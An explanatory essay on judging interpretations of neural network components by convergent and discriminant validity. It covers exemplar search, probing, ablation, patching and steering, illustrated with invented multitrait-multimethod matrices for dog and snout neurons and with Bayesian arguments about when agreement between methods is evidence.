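# Convergent and discriminant validity as a standard for interpretations of neural network internals

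## What an interpretation claims, and the methods used to test it

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies what happens inside a trained neural network. Developers choose an architecture and a training procedure, and training then sets millions or billions of numbers whose individual purposes no one has specified. Interpretability researchers try to recover those purposes. Much of what they publish consists of interpretations, which are claims that a named part of a network (a component) represents a concept or performs a role. For example, an interpretation might claim that one neuron detects curves or that one direction represents truth.

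Such claims are hard to check because most networks have no known correct interpretation to compare them with. Psychologists have long had the same problem with tests of anxiety or intelligence. They treat it as a question of construct validity, the degree to which evidence supports the claim that a test measures the trait it is named after. A few interpretability papers, including *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (2026), now use the term. Interpretability researchers more often check claims informally, by applying several methods to the same component and seeing whether the results agree.

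### Neurons, directions, features and circuits

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer turns the list of numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called activations. A neuron, or unit, is one position in the list. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a list of activations for every token at every layer.

Suppose that a layer has only three neurons and that a photograph produces the activations h = (3, 2, 4). Anyone interpreting the second neuron looks at the 2 and ignores the rest. But a concept may also lie along a direction, a fixed pattern across several neurons. Take the direction d = (0.6, 0, 0.8), which has length 1. Its strength in this photograph is the dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results:

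d · h = (0.6 × 3) + (0 × 2) + (0.8 × 4) = 5

A second photograph, with activations (0, 2, 0), scores 0 along d, although the second neuron has the same value for both photographs. A single neuron is the direction with a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere.

Directions matter because single neurons often don't correspond to single concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) mentions a neuron in the image network Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and reports one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) reviews one proposed explanation, called superposition, in which a network has more concepts to represent than neurons and so represents them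 as overlapping, nearly perpendicular directions.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate, smaller model used to find those directions. It is trained to rewrite each list of activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Each feature is a direction with a strength attached. In the three-neuron layer, an SAE might have learned five directions, including d and (0, 1, 0). It would then rewrite h as 5 × d plus 2 × (0, 1, 0), with the other three features at zero. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained SAEs of up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token, and together they accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. The features do not describe anything the network keeps in the remainder. They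 also depend on the SAE's training data. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison in which SAEs trained on general pretraining text mostly lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat transcripts had one.

Some interpretations concern larger pieces of a network, such as attention heads and circuits. An attention head is a part of a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, that moves information from one token's position to another's. A circuit is a subset of components and connections that researchers claim carries out a task. *Zoom In*, a 2020 essay on image networks, gives the example of a circuit in which components for eyes, snout, fur and tongue feed a component for a dog's head. Circuits rarely account for everything the network does on a task. Barez, Wu and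 colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, put the typical share at 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in behaviour.

### Four claims under one label

Barez and colleagues describe what would justify calling a neuron the neuron for "blue". Its activation is large whenever the token is "blue" and close to zero otherwise, and altering it pushes the model's output towards or away from blue things. That is a demanding standard, and it bundles together claims that can come apart:

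- The component responds to the concept. When the concept is present, the activation is high.
- The component responds only to the concept. When the activation is high, the concept is present.
- The component carries information about the concept. Someone who knew nothing but the activation could tell, better than by guessing, whether the concept is present.
- The network uses the component to produce its output. Changing the activation changes the output, in a way that has to do with the concept.

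Suppose 100 of 1,000 photographs show a dog. A neuron that is active on 40 photographs, all of dogs, responds only to dogs but misses 60 of them. A neuron that is active on all 1,000 responds to every dog but carries no information about whether a photograph shows one. A neuron that is active on the 900 photographs without dogs and inactive on the other 100 carries perfect information about whether a photograph shows a dog, though hardly anyone would say that it responds to dogs. In all three cases, we can't tell from the counts whether any later layer uses the neuron's activation.

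Published features show the same gaps. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports a feature that activates only on apostrophes, but not on all of them. Templeton and colleagues studied a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge by having another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the text matched the label for roughly 1,000 activations. The text matched well when the activation was strong, but some weak activations were on text about other San Francisco landmarks, so whether the feature responds only to the bridge depends on the activation threshold. The team found it harder to measure how reliably the feature responds to mentions of the bridge, because that requires an unbiased sample of text about it. They did only a basic check, finding that the feature responds to the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages.

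Showing that the network uses a feature requires a different kind of evidence. The same team found a feature that activated on a misspelled variable name in three programming languages, and on errors such as division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in ordinary English. They concluded that it represents errors in code, but added that these tests showed only what the feature responds to. To find its effects, they set its value themselves. Setting it to three times its maximum on a correct program made the model produce a false error message. When they set it to a strongly negative value on a faulty program, the model gave the result that the program would have produced without the fault.

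### The methods, and an imagined dog neuron

Suppose someone suspects that a neuron represents dogs in an image classifier, a network that names the main object in a photograph. The neuron and the test results are invented, but the methods are standard.

Exemplar search is the easiest method to start with. The researcher runs a large set of photographs through the network, records the neuron's activation on each, and looks for what the top twenty or so have in common. (For language models, another language model often does this last step.) The output is a ranked list and a short description. For the dog neuron, all twenty photographs show dogs, most of them facing the camera and many of them on grass. This is evidence that the neuron responds to some dogs and that, at the top of its range, it responds to little else. Exemplar search can't show how the neuron responds to inputs missing from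 the dataset, and looking only at the top examples leaves out its weaker responses. Sharkey and colleagues point to a case in which people assigned very different meanings to the same direction depending on which texts the examples came from.

Researchers can also synthesize inputs instead of searching for them. For images, the usual technique is feature visualization, which starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the neuron's activation, with some constraint that keeps the picture from becoming noisy. Here the resulting picture shows snouts and floppy ears but no grass. This supports the claim that the neuron responds to dogs, and the evidence comes from the pixels' effect on the neuron rather than from what happens to co-occur in photographs. A researcher can also construct inputs by hand, as Templeton and colleagues did with their misspelling in English prose.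 Such near misses directly test whether a component responds only to its concept. The best-known weakness of optimized images is that they can look unlike anything the network will ever process, so they may reveal little about what activates the neuron on ordinary inputs.

Ablation, unlike the previous two methods, measures effects on the network's output. The researcher measures performance on a task, runs the network again with the neuron's activation replaced by zero or by its average over a dataset, and takes the difference in performance. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, slightly prefer the average because there is nothing special about zero. To ablate a direction, one subtracts its contribution, so removing d from h = (3, 2, 4) leaves (0, 2, 0). A careful study also repeats the test on randomly chosen components and on unrelated tasks.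 Suppose that ablating the dog neuron lowers accuracy on dogs from 90 to 75 per cent and leaves accuracy on cats and cars unchanged. Then the network uses the neuron for something to do with dogs. Ablation can miss a component's role if another component can take over, because the output may barely change even though the network normally relies on the ablated one. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which such backups compensated for about 70 per cent of the lost contribution.

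Activation patching is similar to ablation but more selective. It replaces a component's activation with the value the component had on another input. For example, a researcher runs a language model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" with one component's activation swapped for the saved one, and measures how far the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. Because both prompts are English statements about a landmark's location, a shift points to components that handle which landmark it is, whereas ablation could also disrupt the handling of grammar. Patching in this direction tests whether the component was necessary for the answer "Rome". The reverse swap, from the Colosseum run into the Louvre run, tests whether restoring that component alone is sufficient to bring "Rome" back.

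In steering, the researcher adds to the activations along a direction, or sets a feature to a chosen value, during a run to change the output. When Templeton and colleagues set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum observed value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This shows that the feature can change the output. It is weaker evidence that the network relies on the feature in ordinary use, where the value never comes near that level, so *Same Outcome, Different Readout* treats dependence on a direction as a stricter requirement than susceptibility to steering.

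Probing tests the remaining claim, the one about information. The researcher labels a set of photographs as dog or no dog, runs them through the network, saves the activations of one layer, and trains a classifier (the probe) to predict the label from the activations. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on photographs that were not used in training. A linear probe also computes a dot product, which it compares with a threshold. With weights d and a threshold of 4, it would classify the photograph above, which scores 5, as a dog. A probe applied to the suspected neuron alone has only a threshold to learn. If it gets 88 per cent right on a test set in which half the photographs show dogs, the neuron carries information about dogs across ordinary photographs, not only those that activate it most strongly. A probe cannot show whether the network ever uses that information, which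 may be left over from earlier processing.

A researcher has good reason to want all four results. The optimised picture rules out grass as the explanation, the probe covers ordinary dogs outside the top twenty, and the ablation shows that the neuron affects what the network does. Bricken and colleagues made this kind of agreement a condition of a useful decomposition, saying that a feature's effects should be consistent with the interpretation drawn from what activates it. They could treat the effects as a fresh check because their SAE's training had not used them.

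Sharkey and colleagues observe that many attempts to validate an interpretation apply a different method from the one that suggested it. They hold that a conflicting description invalidates the hypothesis, but this does not follow when the two methods test different claims. If the probe had scored 88 per cent and the ablation had changed nothing, the results would not contradict each other, because a neuron can carry information that no later layer uses or that a backup component also supplies.

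Agreement between the methods is also hard to interpret, because all four can support the same wrong label. Suppose the neuron labelled "dog" actually responds to long, furry snouts. The top twenty photographs would still show dogs facing the camera, and the optimised picture would still be full of snouts. Ablating the neuron would still make the network worse at recognising dogs, but not cats or cars. The probe would still do well, because most photographs of dogs include the snout.

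## The multitrait-multimethod standard

The four methods can't rule out the snout explanation because the imagined researcher tested only for dogs. If the researcher had also measured snouts by several methods, they could check whether the dog results agree more with one another than with the snout results. Psychologists have had a procedure for this comparison since 1959.

### Why one trait and one method are not enough

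The procedure grew out of earlier work on construct validity. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, asked how to defend the claim that a test measures something when there is no accepted measure of it. In one of their examples, scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation runs from -1 to 1, and is high when people who score high on one measure also tend to score high on the other.) This correlation can be used to predict sweating without any interpretation of the test. But if someone claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, they have to consider that it might measure academic ambition instead. Other correlations then become relevant. The test correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly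 at all with social class or vocational aims, so ambition becomes an unlikely explanation.

Cronbach and Meehl thought that a construct such as anxiety gets its meaning from a network of laws that connect it to observations and to other constructs. They acknowledged that when two tests of one construct fail to correlate as expected, the correlation alone can't show whether the fault lies in one test, the other, or the idea of the construct.

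Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed that researchers measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and put all the correlations in one table. They wanted several methods because every test is a "trait-method unit", whose scores depend on both the trait and the procedure used to measure it. Scores on an honesty questionnaire, for example, depend on how honest people are and how readily they tick flattering answers. Variation that comes from the procedure is called method variance. Campbell and Fiske mention an old study in which ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated 0.63 with ratings of their voice quality. The raters' general opinion of each teacher seems to have influenced every rating, which psychologists call a halo effect. But with only one method, nobody can rule out that the two traits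 are really related.

They used the same idea to separate reliability from validity. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure a trait by methods that are as similar as possible, such as the same questionnaire given twice, while validity is agreement between attempts that use methods as different as possible. The difference is one of degree, so agreement between two similar questionnaires is closer to evidence of reliability than of validity.

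Agreement of this kind is convergent validity. Campbell and Fiske also required discriminant validity, because anyone who proposes a new trait implies that it differs from the traits already in use. So a test can fail by correlating too highly with tests of other traits.

### The matrix and its four criteria

Campbell and Fiske illustrated their procedure with invented correlations for three unnamed traits and three unnamed methods. Trochim's textbook page *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* makes the example more concrete. The traits are pupils' self-esteem (E), self-disclosure (D) and locus of control (L), which is roughly how far people believe they control what happens to them. The methods are a questionnaire (Q), a teacher's rating (T) and a parent's rating (P).

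| | EQ | DQ | LQ | ET | DT | LT | EP | DP | LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EQ | (0.89) | | | | | | | | |
| DQ | 0.51 | (0.89) | | | | | | | |
| LQ | 0.38 | 0.37 | (0.76) | | | | | | |
| ET | **0.57** | 0.22 | 0.09 | (0.93) | | | | | |
| DT | 0.22 | **0.57** | 0.10 | 0.68 | (0.94) | | | | |
| LT | 0.11 | 0.11 | **0.46** | 0.59 | 0.58 | (0.84) | | | |
| EP | **0.56** | 0.22 | 0.11 | **0.67** | 0.42 | 0.33 | (0.94) | | |
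| DP | 0.23 | **0.58** | 0.12 | 0.43 | **0.66** | 0.34 | 0.67 | (0.92) | |
| LP | 0.11 | 0.11 | **0.45** | 0.34 | 0.32 | **0.58** | 0.58 | 0.60 | (0.85) |

The table has four kinds of entry:

- Same trait, same method (in brackets). These are the reliabilities, from 0.76 to 0.94.
- Same trait, different methods (in bold). These are the validity values, from 0.45 to 0.67.
- Different traits, same method. Self-esteem and self-disclosure, both measured by questionnaire, correlate at 0.51. The range is 0.37 to 0.68.
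- Different traits, different methods. Self-esteem by questionnaire and self-disclosure by teacher's rating correlate at 0.22. The range is 0.09 to 0.43.

Campbell and Fiske's criterion for convergence requires the bold values to be clearly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing, and all nine are. The remaining criteria concern discrimination.

A bold value should exceed the correlations in its row and column that share neither trait nor method. For example, the questionnaire's self-esteem score correlates 0.57 with the teacher's rating of self-esteem, but only 0.22 and 0.11 with the teacher's ratings of the other two traits. The teacher's rating of self-esteem correlates only 0.22 and 0.09 with the other two questionnaire scores. All nine bold values pass this test too. Campbell and Fiske remarked that published tests frequently failed this requirement, though it might seem too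 obvious to need stating.

It is harder for a bold value to exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the same method. The questionnaire scores meet this standard, though only narrowly for self-esteem (0.57 and 0.56 against 0.51). The teachers' ratings do not, since their ratings of self-esteem correlate 0.68 with their own ratings of self-disclosure, but 0.57 with the questionnaire's measure of self-esteem and 0.67 with the parents'. None of the six teacher and parent measures fully meets the standard, and Campbell and Fiske thought this was probably typical of real data.

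The last criterion is that the traits should show the same pattern of correlations whichever methods are used to measure them. Here self-esteem and self-disclosure are the most closely correlated pair in every part of the table, so the matrix meets this criterion.

The example also shows why a high validity value can mislead. Teacher and parent ratings of the same trait correlate at 0.64 on average, the highest of any pair of methods. But their ratings of different traits also correlate, at 0.36 on average, which leaves a margin of 0.27. Questionnaires and teacher ratings have a lower average correlation for the same trait, 0.53, but a larger margin, 0.39. Campbell and Fiske used the teacher and parent figures to illustrate shared method variance, which raises all the correlations between two methods, including those for the same trait. They concluded that a researcher can usually hope only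 for evidence of relative validity, meaning agreement about a trait beyond what the methods have in common.

### Two real failures

Most of the published matrices that Campbell and Fiske collected looked worse than the one they invented. In a 1934 study, Kelley and Krey had schoolchildren rate one another's courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and also measured these traits with a word-association test. The children's ratings of different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78, close to the reliabilities of the ratings. But their ratings of each trait correlated with the word-association measure of the same trait at only 0.10 to 0.16. The children seem to have mostly rated their overall opinion of each classmate rather than four separate traits.

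The association test's low reliabilities, from 0.28 to 0.42, partly explain the failure. A common correction for random error divides a correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For these four traits, the corrected correlations between methods are still only 0.18 to 0.28, so unreliability can't account for most of the failure.

The George Washington Social Intelligence Test failed in a different way. R. L. Thorndike compared it with a test of general mental alertness in 1936, and Campbell and Fiske rearranged six of the subtests as a matrix. Each trait had one subtest based on memory, one on comprehension and one on vocabulary. The three social intelligence subtests correlated with one another at 0.30, 0.23 and 0.31, which taken alone suggests modest convergence at most. The social comprehension subtest, which tested sense of humour, correlated 0.31 with the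 social subtest on recognising mental states and 0.40 with the mental alertness vocabulary subtest. On average, the social subtests correlated slightly less with one another than with mental alertness subtests of a different kind. The matrix therefore gave no evidence that social intelligence was a separate ability. The mental alertness subtests correlated with one another at 0.38, 0.58 and 0.48, so the use of three different methods does not by itself explain the poor result.

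Campbell and Fiske then swapped the traits and methods in the same data, treating memory, comprehension and vocabulary as the traits and social and abstract content as the methods. This analysis gives some support to comprehension (0.48) and vocabulary (0.47) as distinct abilities, but not to memory (0.31). Whether something counts as a trait or a method depends on what the researcher wants to know.

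### What plays the part of a person in a network

Two of the three ingredients carry over to neural networks fairly directly. The traits are the concepts or roles that interpretations assign to components, such as "dog" or "snout". The methods are exemplar search, probing, ablation and the others, provided researchers can turn their results into scores. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) splits a reading of a concept from neurons into the stimuli, which are the inputs given to the model, and the arithmetic, which turns the resulting activations into one statement per neuron. This split helps researchers judge how different two methods are. If both apply different arithmetic to the same stimuli, a quirk in the stimuli can affect both. Repeating one method on a fresh sample of photographs would measure little more than its reliability.

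A correlation is computed across many cases, which in the multitrait-multimethod matrix are people. It is less obvious what the cases should be in a network, where they could be components or inputs.

Suppose that neurons take the place of the people tested in a multitrait-multimethod study. Each of 1,000 neurons gets one dog score from exemplar search (perhaps the share of its top hundred photographs that show dogs) and another from ablation (the loss of accuracy on dogs when the neuron is removed). The correlation between the two sets of scores shows whether the methods tend to pick out the same neurons. It tests the methods but can't settle the interpretation of any one neuron, just as a valid anxiety test can still be wrong about a particular patient. The result may also be fragile, because if only five of the neurons have anything to do with dogs, those five will largely determine the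 correlation and the other 995 will contribute mostly noise.

If the cases are inputs, each of 1,000 photographs gets one dog reading from each method. One reading could be the activation of a neuron found by exemplar search, and the other could be the output of a probe trained on the whole layer. The correlation then measures how closely the two readings rise and fall together across the photographs. They might do so almost perfectly even if the network uses only one of the two directions. This version also suits feature visualization poorly, because that method produces a picture for a neuron rather than a score for each photograph.

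Two tools can appear to agree or disagree depending on whether their scores are correlated within each post or across posts. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) compared two text-analysis tools that score posts on a set of psychological traits. Within a single post, the two tools' trait scores had an average correlation of 0.71. Across posts, their scores for the same trait had an average correlation of 0.06. Tools that both score the same traits high and the same traits low in nearly every post would produce this pattern, even if they didn't agree at all on how posts differ. The paper attributes the low correlation to differences in calibration, but this can't be the whole explanation, because shifting or rescaling all of a tool's scores leaves a correlation unchanged.

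Some researchers use whole AI models in place of human test-takers. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares how 56 benchmarks rank models, and checks whether benchmarks of the same concept agree more than benchmarks of different concepts. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) correlates the models' scores on its own questionnaire with their scores on a standard personality inventory. These designs test claims about what a benchmark or questionnaire measures, not claims about what a part of a network does.

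A low correlation between two methods is not necessarily a reason to discard either. Campbell and Fiske listed three possible explanations: neither method measures the trait, only one does, or the trait is not a single thing. The third is worth considering in a network, where carrying information about dogs and affecting the answer "dog" are separate properties. If probing and ablation scores disagree across neurons, "dog neuron" may be a name for two different roles.

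### An invented matrix for dogs, snouts and cars

The table illustrates the comparison with invented numbers for an image classifier. Three methods score each of 1,000 neurons for dogs (D), snouts (S) and cars (C), and the table shows the correlations between these scores across the neurons. The exemplar search (X) score is the share of the neuron's top hundred photographs that contain the concept. The probing (P) score is the accuracy of a probe that uses only that neuron. The ablation (A) score is the loss of accuracy on photographs that contain the concept. The table omits the reliabilities.

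| | DX | SX | CX | DP | SP | CP | DA | SA | CA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DX | – | | | | | | | | |
| SX | 0.79 | – | | | | | | | |
| CX | 0.16 | 0.16 | – | | | | | | |
| DP | **0.66** | 0.72 | 0.07 | – | | | | | |
| SP | 0.70 | **0.77** | 0.07 | 0.81 | – | | | | |
| CP | 0.07 | 0.07 | **0.72** | 0.16 | 0.16 | – | | | |
| DA | **0.58** | 0.63 | 0.06 | **0.59** | 0.63 | 0.06 | – | | |
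| SA | 0.64 | **0.70** | 0.07 | 0.66 | **0.70** | 0.07 | 0.74 | – | |
| CA | 0.06 | 0.07 | **0.68** | 0.07 | 0.07 | **0.68** | 0.22 | 0.22 | – |

A researcher who had measured only dogs would report three correlations, 0.66, 0.58 and 0.59. Three quite different methods pick out much the same neurons, so the researcher might naturally conclude that the dog neurons had passed a test of convergence.

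The snout scores undermine this conclusion. Exemplar search's dog score correlates 0.66 with the probe's dog score but 0.70 with the probe's snout score. The same is true of every pair of methods, so the dog scores fail even the criterion that Campbell and Fiske thought almost too obvious to mention. The snout scores pass it, with validity values of 0.77, 0.70 and 0.70. The most natural reading is that the dog scores are slightly poor measures of snouts. Neither concept passes the comparison within a single method, where dog and snout scores correlate at 0.74 to 0.81. The matrix passes the criterion about patterns, because dogs and snouts are the closest pair throughout, but a confusion that affects all three methods alike would produce the same result.

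The car scores pass every test. If the researcher had chosen cars as the only comparison, the dog scores would have looked excellent, because agreement between methods on dogs was at least 0.58 and correlations with cars across methods were at most 0.07. Campbell and Fiske warned that researchers can show only that a trait differs from those measured alongside it, not from all others. Their example was social poise, which is probably easy to distinguish from aesthetic interests but which researchers should also distinguish from leadership. The informative comparison is usually with a concept that someone might plausibly confuse with the labeled one.

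Even so, the matrix doesn't prove that these neurons detect snouts. Dogs and snouts usually appear together, so the two sets of scores would correlate whichever of them the neurons responded to. To tell which, the researcher would need photographs of dogs with hardly any snout, such as pugs, and of other animals with snouts, such as foxes.

Scores for different concepts might also correlate because some neurons may matter to almost everything the network does, so that ablating them lowers accuracy on dogs, snouts and cars alike. One response is to subtract each neuron's average score before computing the correlations. *EviDial* (2026) subtracted each person's average in a matrix of nine depression symptoms and five assessment protocols. The average correlation between different symptoms under the same protocol fell from 0.31 to -0.07, while the correlation for the same symptom across protocols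 fell only from 0.74 to 0.62. Part of such a fall is arithmetic, since scores centred on their own mean must add up to zero. Subtracting the average also treats the general level as a nuisance, when it may be a real property of the person or the neuron.

### Criticisms and repairs

Campbell and Fiske deliberately offered no summary statistic. They wanted researchers to use the matrix to improve their tests, and thought a single number would be premature. Schmitt and Stults, in *Methodology Review*, describe the objections that followed. The criteria do not measure how badly a matrix has failed. They do not separate method variance from random error, so one unreliable test can make another appear to have more method variance than it does. They also rest on unstated assumptions, for instance that a method affects all traits equally.

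Comparing average correlations is a simple way to estimate trait and method effects. In an example from Schmitt and Stults, five raters judged people on four aspects of performance. Ratings that shared neither rater nor aspect correlated at 0.29 on average, which serves as a baseline. Ratings of different aspects by the same rater correlated at 0.52, so the halo effect accounts for 0.23 of the variance. Ratings of the same aspect by different raters correlated at 0.42, so the trait accounts for only 0.13. However, this calculation treats trait and method effects as independent, and it does not evaluate individual measures.

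Factor models represent each score as a weighted sum of an unobserved trait, an unobserved method effect and an error, with the weights estimated from the correlations. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* that the model closest to Campbell and Fiske's reasoning, which lets traits correlate with traits and methods with methods, often fails to converge or produces impossible results, such as negative variances, even on simulated data built to fit it. Simpler models are more stable because they restrict the form that method effects can take, but experts disagree about which of them to use.

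Marsh and colleagues keep the original comparisons but improve the correlations used in them. Where possible, they measure each combination of trait and method with several questions so they can correct for measurement error. They then compute standard errors for the differences between kinds of correlation. They also treat traits and methods symmetrically, so that differences between methods can be interesting in their own right. This last change suits interpretability, where researchers often want to understand the difference between probing and ablation.

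Their worked example uses data from 18,047 eighth-grade students, with five traits, such as self-concept and achievement, and five school subjects in place of methods. The same trait in different subjects correlated at 0.43 on average. That was 0.28 higher than the correlation between different traits in different subjects, but only 0.04 higher than the correlation between different traits in the same subject. With so many students, even the 0.04 difference is statistically significant, so researchers still have to judge whether a margin is large enough to matter.

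Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, similarly objects that comparing correlations gives no principled threshold for failure. Coston proposes a statistical test of whether an algorithm predicts its intended outcome better than a specified outcome it should not predict. The test needs only one measure of the second outcome, whereas a full multitrait-multimethod matrix needs every trait measured by every method. In an admissions example, the test established discriminant validity with respect to gender but not race. Failure to establish it is inconclusive because the test may miss a real difference. One could adapt the test to a single neuron by asking whether its activation predicts dogs better than it predicts snouts.

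Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, make a more basic objection, to the reliance on correlation. For them, a test is valid if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. One could accept this definition and still use Campbell and Fiske's matrix to collect evidence of validity. The definition also suggests experiments that are hard to do on people and easy to do on networks, because a researcher can edit a photograph and run it through the network again. But showing causation does not by itself rule out a wrong label. Adding a dog to a photograph usually adds a snout, so the presence of a dog does cause a snout neuron to activate, and a researcher could mislabel it a dog neuron. To find the mistake, the researcher would have to vary dogs and snouts separately, and would have little reason to do that without first considering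 snouts as a rival explanation.

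## When agreement between methods is weak evidence

In the invented matrix, three quite different methods picked out the same "dog" neurons, although the neurons may have been responding to snouts. Researchers still have a reason to trust an interpretation more when several methods support it. Their reasoning is roughly this:

1. Unrelated methods would be unlikely to agree by accident.
2. These methods are unrelated, and they agree.
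3. So their finding is probably real.

Philosophers of science call a finding robust if several different methods produce it. They disagree about how often such agreement is good evidence for the finding, and the hardest claim to defend is usually that the methods are unrelated.

### Agreement that would be a remarkable accident

Hacking, in *Microscopes*, gives an example in which the reasoning works well. A low-power electron microscope shows small dots in blood platelets, called dense bodies, which could be real structures or artefacts of the microscope. Hacking's mentor, Richard Skaer, expected to show that they were artefacts. He compared electron microscope pictures with pictures from a fluorescence microscope, which detects light that a stained specimen gives off. The specimens lay on a tiny metal grid with lettered squares, so he could be sure he was looking at the same part of the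 same cell. The dots appeared in the same places in both sets of pictures. The two microscopes rely on physical processes with almost nothing in common, and Hacking thought it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if both produced the same false pattern.

Agreement on a whole arrangement of dots is hard to explain as an accident because so many other arrangements are possible. Hudson (2026), in *Convergence Arguments in the Philosophy of Science*, adapts a similar example from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, in which ten witnesses report the same number plate, a random string of six letters and digits. There are about 2.2 billion such strings, so even bad witnesses would almost never guess the same one. Interpretations are usually much less specific. If the only question is whether a neuron represents dogs, two methods that each gave a positive result at random half the time would both support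 the interpretation a quarter of the time.

Hacking did not think his argument was conclusive, and he pointed out that it leaves open what the dense bodies are. Similarly, when two methods single out the same neuron, they support the claim that something about it is distinctive, which is a weaker claim than that it represents dogs.

### How much a second result adds

Suppose a method gives a positive result for 80 per cent of correct interpretations and 20 per cent of incorrect ones. Suppose also that, before any test, an interpretation has a 20 per cent chance of being right. A positive result is four times as likely if the interpretation is right as if it is wrong, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4. Multiplying this by the prior odds of 1 to 4 gives odds of 1 to 1 that the interpretation is right, or a probability of 0.5.

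Now a second method with the same error rates also gives a positive result. The table shows how much this adds.

| Evidence | Probability if right | Probability if wrong | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the interpretation is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One positive result | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Two, independent | 0.64 | 0.04 | 16 | 0.8 |
| Two, the second copying the first half the time | 0.72 | 0.12 | 6 | 0.6 |
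| Two, the second always copying the first | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | 0.5 |

The two results are independent here if, once we know whether the interpretation is right, knowing one result doesn't help us predict the other. We can then multiply the probabilities, so the chance of two positive results is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for a correct interpretation and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for an incorrect one. If the second result repeats the first in half of cases and is otherwise independent, these probabilities become 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.72 and 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.12. If the second result always repeats the first, it adds no evidence.

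A high rate of agreement doesn't show that the methods are independent. If shared negative results count as agreement too, the independent methods agree on 68 per cent of interpretations. The figure rises to 84 per cent when one method copies the other half the time, and to 100 per cent when it always does.

Even independent agreement may not make a finding probable. If only one in 100 candidate interpretations is right, which is plausible when researchers try many labels on many neurons, an interpretation with two independent positive results still has only a 0.14 probability of being right.

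Methods can also be related without one copying the other. Suppose neither method affects the other, but a fifth of wrong interpretations (such as "dog" for a snout neuron) always produce positive results from both, and the rest never do. For correct interpretations, the methods still make their mistakes independently. The probability of two positive results is then 0.64 if the interpretation is right and 0.20 if it is wrong. The ratio is 3.2, so the final probability that the interpretation is right is 0.44. This is lower than the 0.5 after one positive result, because the second method sometimes misses a correct interpretation but never rejects a wrong one that the first method accepted.

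For this reason, it isn't enough that two methods look very different. In *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, Stegenga and Menon argue that evidence can depend on different materials, assumptions or theories without being probabilistically independent, and that such differences alone don't justify an argument from robustness.

### Random errors and systematic errors

A second positive result can be stronger evidence when it comes from the same instrument as the first than when it comes from a separate one. Bovens and Hartmann showed this in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, using a model where a reliable instrument is always right and an unreliable one gives positive results at random. Suppose an instrument has a 20 per cent chance of being reliable and, if unreliable, gives a positive result 20 per cent of the time. In a simplified version of the model, one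 positive result has a likelihood ratio of 2.25. Two positive results have a ratio of about 5.1 if they come from separate instruments and 7.25 if they come from the same one. An unreliable instrument would give two positive results only 4 per cent of the time, so a second positive result from the same instrument is good evidence that it is reliable.

Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objected that unreliable scientific methods are rarely random in this way. An economist who computes a misleading correlation and runs the same command again will get the same answer, and no one will find it reassuring. Claveau therefore changed the model so that an unreliable source is biased, meaning it always gives the same answer whatever the truth. With the numbers above, a second positive result from the same source leaves the ratio at 2.25, and separate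 sources give stronger evidence.

One of Claveau's examples is the OPERA experiment, which appeared to have detected neutrinos travelling faster than light. Repeating it with the same equipment would have persuaded few physicists. The ICARUS experiment used the same neutrino beam but a different detector, so it could expose a fault in OPERA's detector but not in the beam. In most real cases, too, the sources share some causes of error but not others. Claveau found that making two such sources more independent can occasionally weaken the evidence, but only when each has less than an 18 per cent chance of being reliable. In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier later found that this can happen whatever the sources' chance of being reliable.

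For interpretability, the difference between random and systematic error matters more than these exceptions. Exemplar search on the same network and the same photographs returns the same list every time, so its consistency is no evidence that the label is right. There is some reason to expect systematic errors. In *Interpreting the Methods that Interpret Language Models*, Kamp studied feature attribution methods, which score how much each input token contributed to the output. Different methods often give different scores for the same prediction, and Kamp traces the disagreement to systematic biases in the methods and the models. Methods with similar biases could agree because they make the same errors.

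### Group selection and the mesosome

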